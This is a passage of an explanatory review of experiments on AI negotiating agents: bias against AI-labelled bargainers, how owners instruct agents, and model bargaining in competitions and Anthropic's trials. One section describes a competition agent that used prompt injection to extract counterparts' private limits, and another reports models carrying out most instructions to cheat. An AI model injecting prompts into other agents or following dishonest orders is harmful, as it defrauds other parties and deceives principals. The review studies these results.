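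In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about £0.73 per round and those labelled Human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. The gap began with the opening offers. A player labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI also favoured Human opponents. Other players left AI-labelled players out of deals slightly more often, but most of the earnings gap came from the worse terms AI-labelled players got when they were included.

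The group played ten rounds with the same members, and the gap showed no clear sign of shrinking. If low expectations of AI were the only cause, the gap might have narrowed as players saw their AI opponents behave like people. The experiment doesn't establish why the gap persisted, and people may respond differently to an actual AI agent that refuses more consistently than a person would.

Some groups read that the AI players were autonomous, and others that each one represented a human. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. There was little sign that representing a human helped, though the data could not quite rule out a small benefit. A person who sends an agent to bargain in a group may therefore start with a worse offer than they would get in person. If the agent then refuses to lower its demands, the other two players can make a deal without it.

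### How far people yield

The table compares the main experiments in which people could refuse a machine's offer. The figures from Treiman and colleagues cover only partner type, not the effect of training.

| Study | Machine | Who gets its earnings | Difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blount | Random device | Another participant | Fewer for the device |
| Sanfey | Computer partner | No one named | 16% instead of 47% at $2; 34% instead of 61% at $1 |
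| Zenkić and colleagues | Computerised roulette wheel | Another participant | 10% instead of 17% |
| Treiman and colleagues | AI partner | No one named | No significant difference |
| Ozkes and colleagues | Three kinds of algorithm | No one, or a person | No general difference |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | No one | 14.0% instead of 14.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Possibly another participant | 2.4% instead of 14.7% |

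People yield more to a machine that decides at random. The evidence that they yield more to an AI that bargains is much weaker, and Borthakur and Dvorak's experiments suggest they yield less. The large drop in refusals when a human benefited from the AI's offer comes from 52 people, and that human had no part in the offer. None of the experiments in the table tested a low offer that a principal had ordered and would profit from.

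A modest effect would be enough to make 280 a better asking price than 250 for the bicycle seller. Suppose 47% of buyers would refuse to pay 280 to a person, as in Sanfey's experiment. If an agent reduced refusals by the same proportion as the roulette wheel did, about 28% would refuse, and asking 280 would gain the seller about 58 on average. If buyers treated the agent as they would treat the seller, the average gain would stay at 42, and the seller would do better to ask for 250.

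## What people tell their agents to do

An agent will hold out for 280 only if the bicycle seller tells it to. Someone who would be embarrassed to ask a neighbour for 80% of the gain might type that demand into an app. Or they might see the figure in writing, find it greedy and type 250 instead. Experiments have found both effects.

People might instruct an agent to bargain more fairly than they would themselves, because writing instructions takes planning. A person haggling reacts to one offer at a time, while a person programming an agent has to decide how it should respond to every offer it might receive. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch argued in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018) that people programming agents look for a rule that fits all the cases, and often settle on a social norm such as an even split.

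But acting through someone else could also make people more selfish, because an intermediary puts distance between the principal and the person who loses, and takes some of the blame. De Melo and colleagues describe research by Bazerman and colleagues on drug companies, which prefer to act through intermediaries when they raise a price steeply. Consumers were less angry when an intermediary raised the price than when the company did, and a principal who expects less anger has less reason to hold back.

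### Programming an agent offer by offer

In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, 197 people proposed how to split 20 lottery tickets with a stranger. Some made the offer themselves, and others set the number that an agent would offer. Everyone played both an ultimatum game and an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Across the two games, people offered an average of 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 in person. In the bicycle sale, that is roughly the difference between asking 264 through an agent and 268 in person. The effect is small and only just statistically significant.

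Responders changed their behavior more. In the second experiment, 198 people responded to offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. They accepted 62% of the time in person, but only 39% when they had programmed an agent to answer. Both figures are averages across the two games. People accepted much less often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, where a refusal is only symbolic.

People who used agents asked for less as proposers and were less willing to accept poor offers as responders. De Melo and colleagues call both results an increase in fairness, but a counterpart would welcome only the first. An agent with such an owner would open with a moderate price, then reject poor offers more reliably than the owner would in person. It would hold out for something closer to an even split than to 80 out of 100.

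People seem to be stricter through agents mainly because they decide before the offer arrives. Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis had already linked stricter responses to listing acceptable offers in advance. De Melo and colleagues compared this procedure with programming an agent in a third experiment with 300 people. Responders accepted 60% of low offers when deciding on the spot, 45% through an agent and 46% when they listed their decisions beforehand without an agent. Approval steps in consumer agents may therefore make owners more likely to concede, as well as giving them the chance, because an owner who is asked whether to accept 215 is deciding on the spot again.

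The second experiment also tested moral distance. People who programmed an agent felt more distant from their counterpart than people who played directly, but they followed the norm of an even split more closely. Distance alone therefore doesn't necessarily make instructions more selfish.

In the last experiment, 96 people tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over the price, the warranty and the financing. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, and sellers who made no deal got no lottery tickets. Their counterpart followed a script, opening with an offer worth 30 points and reaching only 140 by the sixth and final round. In person, 44% of sellers reached a deal, compared with 23% through agents. The agents' final demands averaged 484 points, compared with 307 in person.

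The experiment's design may have exaggerated this difference. Sellers trained their agents by responding to a stingy, a medium and a generous example offer for each round, and the generous examples reached 470 points. The generous examples may have led these sellers to expect better offers later, whereas sellers who negotiated in person saw only the stingy offers.

De Melo and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results on whether people program agents to act as they would themselves. Some found no difference, while Grosz and colleagues found that people demanded more through a representative. In a game where players could trust each other and take revenge, Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found that people who programmed agents trusted about as much as people who played directly, but took slightly more revenge. Carrying out a threat is more like taking revenge than like rejecting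 a low offer, so it would be useful to know whether this small increase is reliable.

In 2019, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch published a larger study of social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that the 1,225 volunteers in these computerised experiments cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles than when they drove themselves. Gratch had expected the opposite because of earlier work on human intermediaries, according to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*.

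*User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, in Cosmos, reports that the effect persisted when volunteers could reprogram their vehicles during the interaction. People could therefore benefit from planning ahead without giving up their override. They also adjusted their programs in response to how their counterparts behaved, so a cooperative program might not stay cooperative for long against a hard bargainer.

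### Asking for profit without saying how

An owner who programs every reply knows what the agent will do, but one who types "get me the best price" can avoid thinking about it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether such vague instructions make people less scrupulous, using a game about cheating instead of bargaining. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

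| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By setting an explicit rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

These rates come from a study of 597 people. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at nearly the same rates as in the first. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method was available. So there was no sign that people sought out vagueness, although they took advantage of it when they had it.

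Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. This doesn't explain why honesty also fell under explicit rules, from 95% to 75%, when participants had to enter each false report themselves. The researchers hadn't anticipated that drop. Delegating the task seems to have made some people more willing to lie, even when they knew exactly what they were ordering.

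Most owners of AI agents write their instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for both a human agent and a language model. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate under explicit rules. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the model than from the person. A fourth study replaced the die with a 35% tax on earnings, which went to the Red Cross. People wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. How people gave instructions therefore mattered much more than whether the recipient was a machine.

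The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late 2026. An explicit ban on false reports, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most, and general reminders about honesty reduced it less. A human go-between may protect the other side by refusing to pass on a shabby demand, but these models usually did what they were told.

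People can also get a dishonest agent without giving it any instructions. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past die reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If this carries over to bargaining, people who would not write "refuse everything below 280" themselves could still choose an agent known for never conceding.

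Cheating is an imperfect stand-in for hard bargaining, because asking 280 for a bicycle isn't dishonest and many sellers would feel no need to hide it. Deniability should matter more for tactics that an owner would be ashamed to dictate, such as inventing a rival buyer or threatening to post false accusations. A seller who writes "get the most you can" hasn't asked for either, but a model might use such tactics to meet that goal. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker in 2024.

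### Instructions after a tough opponent

Experience can make people harsher. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) asked people to imagine they had bought software to negotiate for them, then rate 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise it) to 7 (certainly would). The milder tactics included expressing sympathy and opening with a demand far above what the owner hopes to get. Others involved lying about the owner's goals or exaggerating the owner's alternatives.

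Participants then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a computer agent and rated the tactics again. The agent was either tough or fair, and either polite or rude. One rude agent would answer complaints about an offer with "Well, so does your face!" The tough agents began by demanding nearly everything and conceded gradually. They earned an average of 36.6 points, compared with 32.1 for the fair agents. Their human opponents averaged 24.7 points, compared with 30.1 for people who faced fair agents.

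In Mell and colleagues' analysis of 225 people, those who had faced a tough agent became more willing to authorise deception, which included lying, withholding information and strategic displays of negative emotion. The agent's rudeness had no significant effect. None of the computer agents lied or withheld information, so people weren't simply copying those tactics. They may have decided that their own agent would need every advantage.

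The software was imaginary, so approving a nasty tactic had no consequences for participants. The list also contained no threats to harm the counterpart, so it is unclear how many owners would authorise coercion. Still, the result suggests that hard bargaining by some agents could lead other people to tell theirs to bargain more aggressively, even if everyone started with fairly decent intentions.

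### How instructions affect the deal

People who want the same thing can still give their agents very different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write a negotiating playbook for an agent that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a sale would create a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in as many simulated negotiations as they liked. Their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won. Other people negotiated the same sale themselves.

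According to Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, people negotiating in person most often split the surplus evenly. The agents' results varied at least as much, clustering at an even split and at zero, which is also what both sides got if they made no deal. Bronevetsky reports that the individuals behind the agents accounted for 73% of the variation. The wording of the prompts explained 63%, but measured characteristics such as demographics and negotiating experience explained only about 17%. Switching to another model made little difference.

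Everyone had the same financial goal, so these differences don't show that some people wanted to bargain harder than others. Some were better at turning the goal into instructions, an ability that *Agentic Interactions* calls "machine fluency". People may therefore create an agent that is tougher or softer than they intended.

The experiment also discouraged the kind of order Schelling had in mind. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts. Bronevetsky describes the bad ones as setting strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones described the strategy and overall goals more fully. An owner who follows this advice gives the agent more discretion, which may help in a complicated negotiation but weakens the commitment.

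Instructions can also reflect the owner's relationship with the other side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told their agents how to trade belongings with co-workers. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the buyers would be colleagues. Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining also set asking prices about $26 higher on average.

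Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with Imas and colleagues' results. The results may differ because the people haggling over the Camry wrote whole strategies and could rehearse them, while the employees described what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes.

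### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may also hand over only part of a negotiation. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Each person played three games and had a different kind of help from the same language model in each:

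- The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could edit or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The Delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had. The table shows which kind of help people said they would choose again, how often they used it, and how total gains changed compared with groups that had no AI. Gains are given as a share of the maximum possible, and groups without AI achieved 53.7%.

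| Help available | Would choose it again | Used for offers | Used for replies | Change in group's gains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 54.9% | 28.5% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 43.4% | 27.3% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 48.5% | 26.4% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI help. People who preferred the Advisor often said they liked staying in control, but only access to the Delegate noticeably increased the group's gains. That result is tentative, partly because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. A difference this large would also arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, or 10% after correcting for the three comparisons.

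Zhu and colleagues think that people lost some of the benefit by filtering the model's suggestions. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing from the Coach. Time pressure may have contributed, because the model took over 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond.

The Delegate doesn't appear to have raised gains by bargaining hard at other players' expense. In games where it was available, people who never used it for offers gained slightly more than those who did. But they had chosen not to use it, and may simply have been better traders.

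People used the Delegate for almost half of their offers but only about a quarter of their decisions to accept or refuse. With all three kinds of help, they relied on the AI less for these decisions as the game went on. The difference between offers and decisions is the most telling result about commitment, because a commitment would have removed the players' power to accept less, and they mostly kept it. A bicycle seller with the same habits would let the agent ask for 280, then take over when the buyer offers 250.

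### Why people give such different instructions

Vague instructions explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. De Melo and colleagues' participants mostly chose exact offers and replies, and acted more fairly through agents than in person. Köbis and colleagues' participants were least honest when they only set a dial. But explicit rules also reduced honesty in the die game, so asking owners to spell out their instructions isn't enough to make them honest.

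The two games also differ in who loses. In the ultimatum game, the player splits money with another participant, and an even split is an obvious rule, while in the die game the money comes from the experimenters and there is no one to share it with. A private seller dealing with a neighbour is closer to the first game, and an employee seeking a refund from a large company may feel closer to the second. No experiment here compared vague goals with exact rules in a bargain against a person, so it isn't clear whether facing a person would offset the temptation of a vague goal.

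People who are fair in a single encounter may not stay fair either. Most of the evidence that planning makes people fairer comes from first or brief encounters, but owners of real agents will see results and revise their prompts. Mell and colleagues found a shift towards deception after only ten minutes with a tough opponent. A company might face all of these pressures at once if a manager who never meets the customers sets an agent a target for reducing refunds and tightens it every month. These experiments give little indication of how far a company would go, because they recruited individuals playing for small sums or trading their own belongings.

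## How hard language models bargain, and whether toughness pays

A bicycle seller who tells an agent to bargain hard may get one that only sounds tough, but with early language models that could be enough to affect the outcome. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) built a test platform called NegotiationArena, where models divided money, traded resources and haggled over prices. Agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by about 20% against GPT-4, and insulting the other agent also shifted the results, although neither tactic changed what a deal was worth to either side.

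People call a negotiator tough because of its tone, its firmness or its skill. An agent with a tough tone writes curt or forceful messages. A firm agent refuses to lower its demand, however politely it writes. A skilled agent gets high prices by opening at a good figure, finding other bidders and working out what the buyer would accept. An agent could write "I'd love you to have it, but 280 is the lowest I can go" and never lower its price, while a ruder agent insults the buyer and then accepts 230. Only firmness resembles a commitment in Schelling's sense, so it matters which of the three an experiment changed.

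### How models bargain by default

Liang and Xu compared nine models' bargaining with the theoretical prediction for rational bargainers. In their game, a seller could make a product for 30 a unit and a buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be about 40 units or about 80. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they never agreed. The prediction was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given what the other's offers have revealed.

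The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and collected 95.4% of the largest possible gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds rather than 2.75, but found better contracts. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, whereas the strongest never did.

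Rational bargainers in this game would always agree, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that models are soft. Other evidence does suggest that they are too mild. In a trading game played by people, language models and specialised Bayesian programs, the language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more and were often rejected, but still made the largest gains. People made concessions to be fair, and under some conditions the language models gained as much as people did. Liang and Xu also describe work by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that language models prioritise reaching agreement more than humans do.

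The split of the gain depended on the model's developer. The table shows the buyer's share when the same model played both sides, and the bicycle price that would give the buyer that share.

| Provider | Buyer's average share | Range across models | Equivalent bicycle price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% | 260 |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% | 250 |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53–91% | 230 |

A buyer's share of 70% could mean that Alibaba's Qwen models are tough buyers or that they are soft sellers. In Liang and Xu's matches between the three providers' best models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other two, which suggests that it is a soft seller. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and won 67% as a buyer. Yet Qwen3-Max had bargained the longest of all nine models when playing itself, averaging 3.75 rounds, so a long negotiation is a poor sign that an agent will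 hold its price.

These tendencies were observed in particular models under particular prompts, and they don't show that a company's models always bargain the same way. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and the prompts for buyers and sellers differed slightly. Liang and Xu cite Hasija and Castillo (2025), who found that agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of anchoring, the pull of an early number on later offers. With OpenAI's models, however, sellers took the larger share.

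### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

An owner's instructions can change a model's default manner of bargaining. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues studied this effect in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to professional negotiators. They wrote instructions for agents, practised on the sale of a used lamp, and received feedback from a trial round over a used table.

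In the final round, the agents negotiated a chair sale, a rental contract and a job contract. The chair sale was only about price, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The contracts covered several issues, and both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. Each agent met every other agent twice in each kind of negotiation. The whole competition produced 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents.

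Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every agent's instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic or sociable, and showing an understanding of the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful, and arguing for one's own interests. An agent could score high on both qualities or on neither. As a check, one of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions.

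| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Own gain from the chair sale | Higher | Higher |
| Own gain from the contracts | Higher | No clear effect |
| Total gain from the contracts | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own gain from the contracts, counting only completed deals | Lower | Higher |

The last row explains much of the rest of the table. Warm agents earned more overall because they closed more deals, and a failed negotiation earned nothing. They did not win better contract terms, and they earned less in the deals they completed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but lost some of that advantage when negotiations collapsed.

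The bicycle seller faces the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm agent asks 250 and sells to 95% of buyers, gaining 50 per sale, or 47.5 per buyer on average. A dominant agent that asks 265 gains 65 per sale, so it would need to sell to about 73% of buyers to do as well. A seller with other interested buyers waiting loses less when one walks away than the agents in the competition did. Curhan, one of the researchers, also says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful.

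In the negotiation transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to fail. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the length may reflect an unwillingness to compromise. If so, the dominance score reflects refusal to compromise as well as tone, and the competition's results don't show how much each contributed to the better terms.

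The competition also does not prove that adding friendly phrases to an agent's instructions would raise its earnings. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The organisers' ranking included the impression an agent left on its counterpart, which gave skilled entrants a reason to choose warmth. With so many negotiations, even small differences can be statistically significant.

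Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that warmth worked differently in dominant agents, so an owner may not have to choose between warmth and dominance. The friendly refusal at 280 could combine some of the benefits of each. Vaccaro told Walsh that cold or ruthless agents "tended to perform worse", though Walsh reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

The messages agents write can also change how they split the gains, but the direction depends on the model. When Liang and Xu restricted two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The same restriction shifted the split towards sellers for Google's mid-range and strongest models. An owner therefore cannot assume that one style of message will help every model.

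### Prompt injection and careful preparation

One of the competition's best agents at winning value for itself, which its entrant had named "Inject+Voss", got its counterparts to reveal the offers they might make, even though their owners had told them to keep those private. It used neither charm nor stubbornness. "Inject" refers to prompt injection, which some of Liu's counterparties also used. "Voss" refers to the negotiation writer Chris Voss, who recommends asking "How am I supposed to do that?" when the other side proposes poor terms.

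The injection and the seller's repeated question worked together. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's agent that fell for the injection might reveal that it could pay 300. If the buyer's agent then offered 240, the seller's agent would ask how it was supposed to accept that, and repeat the question until the offers approached 300. The question sounds only mildly firm, but it has force because the seller's agent has stolen the buyer's limit and doesn't have to guess whether holding out is safe.

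Vaccaro and colleagues found that this agent's counterparts, which were also AI agents, rated it in the bottom 12% of all agents. In a separate check, ratings by simulated and human negotiators had a correlation of 0.576, so one accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. A person might not resent the agent to the same degree, and the injection would probably not work on a person.

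Preparation produced a better overall result. The agent with the most points in the contract negotiations followed instructions to reason step by step before making an offer. It had to:

- establish its own role and rank its goals
- estimate the importance of each issue
- set an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away
- consider what the counterpart might want
- compare several strategies

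The agent also hid this reasoning from its counterpart. It ranked in roughly the top 1% for the total value its negotiations created and second in the competition for the impression it left. An agent that has worked out when to walk away may well refuse a bad offer, but for a reason specific to the deal, unlike an agent ordered to insist on a large share regardless of who is buying.

These results come from one-off negotiations between AI agents in February 2025. If the agents dealt with each other repeatedly, a counterpart could remember an injection and block the next one, or avoid the agent that used it. It could also learn that a warm agent always gives in.

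### Project Deal

Anthropic's two trials with real belongings are a better test of whether the model or the owner's instructions matter more. In the first, Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each in December 2025. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them, and their agents then posted listings, made offers and closed 186 deals on Slack, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods.

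Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings, but only one run determined who got what. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the runs differed. Comparing the runs therefore shows how the same person fared when a stronger or weaker agent sold the same things.

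Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The table compares the estimated effects of having Opus and of giving aggressive instructions. The figures in brackets are p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instead of other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (0.057) | 5.2 percentage points higher (0.43) |
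| Price a seller received | $2.68 higher (0.030) | About $1 higher, allowing for asking prices (0.275) |
| Price a buyer paid | $2.45 lower (0.015) | $0.56 higher (0.778) |

The average item sold for $20.05, so a better model was worth roughly 12% or 13% of the price to a buyer or seller. Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

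Neither sale required an agent that refused to concede, and a low opening price can cost a seller more than a quick concession. Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and several interested buyers then bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down. A second bidder improves a seller's disagreement point, as the rival offer of 240 did in the bicycle example, and Opus gained from that without committing to anything. In one published exchange over the folding bike, the Opus agent suggested $75, was offered $55 and immediately proposed $65.

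The $2.68 and $2.45 figures could overstate the effect of bargaining skill because they compare only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trades. Raw averages are even more misleading. Opus sellers received $5.55 more on average from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers ($24.18 versus $18.63), but the buyer's model explains less than half of that gap after accounting for which items they traded.

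Project Deal shows that a better model helped. It found no significant effect from aggressive instructions, but its estimates are too imprecise to show that those instructions were useless. The published estimate and p-value for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction. Aggression could have saved a buyer more than $3, which is more than using Opus saved, or cost them more than $4. For sellers, the plausible range runs from a loss of about $0.75 to a gain of about $2.65.

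Part of the uncertainty comes from the study's design. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own instructions, then had Claude use the interviews to identify which instructions were aggressive. People who wanted to bargain hard may have brought different goods or had different reasons to sell. An instruction like "Negotiate hard" could also lead an agent to refuse more often or merely to sound less friendly, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

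The agents could follow an instruction about tone. One participant, Rowan, asked for an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent wrote about dust storms and pretended to wipe away tears while haggling. This resembles the desperate act that had worked against GPT-4. Opus sellers could apparently play along and still ask a reasonable price, but one example is weak evidence.

### Why the losing side did not notice

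People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to feel that they had lost. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank all four runs after seeing the results. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance. The comparison could have missed a modest preference for the better agent, but participants did not overwhelmingly reject the runs in which they had Haiku.

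This matters for hard bargaining because an owner who sees nothing wrong has no reason to step in. Suppose a buyer's weak agent pays 280 for the bicycle when a better one would have paid 255. The buyer still gains 20, receives a polite summary and may be content. Someone who haggled in person would remember asking for less and being refused, but a buyer who used an agent may never see this usual sign that the other side is greedy.

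### Project Swap

In the second trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals with one another on an open trading floor. The aim was to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check whether their agents understood their tastes. An agent and its owner agreed on which of two books ranked higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about their owners. Bargaining firmly is of limited use to such an agent, because it may hold out for a book its owner doesn't want.

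Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Because the company varied the instructions itself, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between owners in Project Deal. Instructions may still have some effect, and a book swap is an odd setting for hard bargaining because two people with different tastes can both do well from a trade, so the main task is to find the right partner.

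In Imas and colleagues' experiment with the used Camry, by contrast, prompts mattered far more than the choice of model. The two findings are compatible if the models in the Camry experiment were closer in ability than Opus and Haiku, or if its participants' prompts varied more than Anthropic's instructions. The Camry participants' prompts set out whole strategies, whereas a seller who types "be aggressive" leaves the strategy to the model.

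### When one side has the better agent

Other experiments confirm that unequal agents produce unequal deals, but the size of the effect varies widely. In simulated retail negotiations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with an agent as capable as the seller's, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. That is far below the 12% in Project Deal. An agent's skill may matter less for items with a known retail price than for a broken bike or a home-made painting, whose value nobody can look up.

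A 2% loss on one phone is small, but a firm whose agent negotiates thousands of contracts would take that loss repeatedly. Stanford HAI warns that suppliers without the resources for a good agent could lose millions as large companies automate their purchasing.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that using a weak agent can hurt a seller more than a buyer. When two copies of GPT-5.2 bargained, the buyer got 37.9% of the gain. Replacing the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced that share only to 35.2%. Reversing the roles, so that GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, moved the split by roughly 17 percentage points, which would put the buyer's share at about 52%. The weaker seller would then get around 14 points less than GPT-5.2 did in the same role. These figures come from one pair of models and may not apply to others.

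The stronger model does not always win a larger share, either. Qwen3-Max was among the best models at finding efficient contracts, but the worst of the three leading models at keeping the gain when it sold. An agent can be very good at working out the ideal quantity and still be poor at defending a price. For the bicycle, where there is no quantity to work out, only the ability to defend a price matters, and a general ranking of model intelligence would be a poor guide to that ability.

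People may soon be the weaker side in many negotiations. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, written by the agents' developers, reports that the agents outperform trained business students from Yale. Yale has also promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which examines which model does best and why. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale's announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

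Skill can make an agent's refusals more effective without making them more credible. A seller's skilled agent might recognise that a buyer has already sold their old bicycle and needs a replacement by Monday, so it could hold out for 280 with little risk of losing the sale. The same agent might accept 240 from a student who has found a similar bicycle elsewhere. Both decisions benefit the seller, but a binding order never to go below 280 would forbid the second.

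### Whether refusing to concede pays

None of these trials gave otherwise identical agents different fixed minimums and told their counterparts about them. The closest evidence comes from Liang and Xu's prompts, which told each agent how much value it and its counterpart would lose with every round. These losses reflect each side's patience, which determines the split in Rubinstein's model. A patient agent loses less by waiting, so it can keep refusing offers.

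Of the factors that Liang and Xu compared in their main design, patience settings explained 90% of the variation in how the models divided the gain. The model's capability, the level of demand and who proposed first explained the other 10%. An agent's willingness to wait therefore seems to strongly influence the split when both sides know about it.

The 90% figure partly reflects how far apart the two sides' settings were. In some negotiations, one side kept 90% of its value after each round while the other kept 40%. If everyone knew the level of demand and the seller proposed first, Rubinstein's formula would give a patient seller about 94% of the gain against an impatient buyer. With the settings reversed, the seller would get about 16%. Differences this large leave little for other factors to explain, and two ordinary owners would rarely differ so much in patience.

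Liang and Xu also point out that an AI agent's patience doesn't have to match its owner's. They distinguish economic patience, which is based on what the owner actually loses from delay, from strategic patience, which is the number set in the agent's prompt. A seller who needs cash by Friday could therefore tell the agent that delay hardly matters, as long as no approval step stretches the rounds from seconds into days.

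Liang and Xu found that choosing an agent's patience setting well could noticeably raise its owner's payoff. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling, so "be as patient as possible" is not a reliable instruction. Extra patience can lengthen a negotiation without changing its result. When Liang and Xu removed the penalty for delay from the prompts, bargaining took longer but the ranking of the providers stayed the same.

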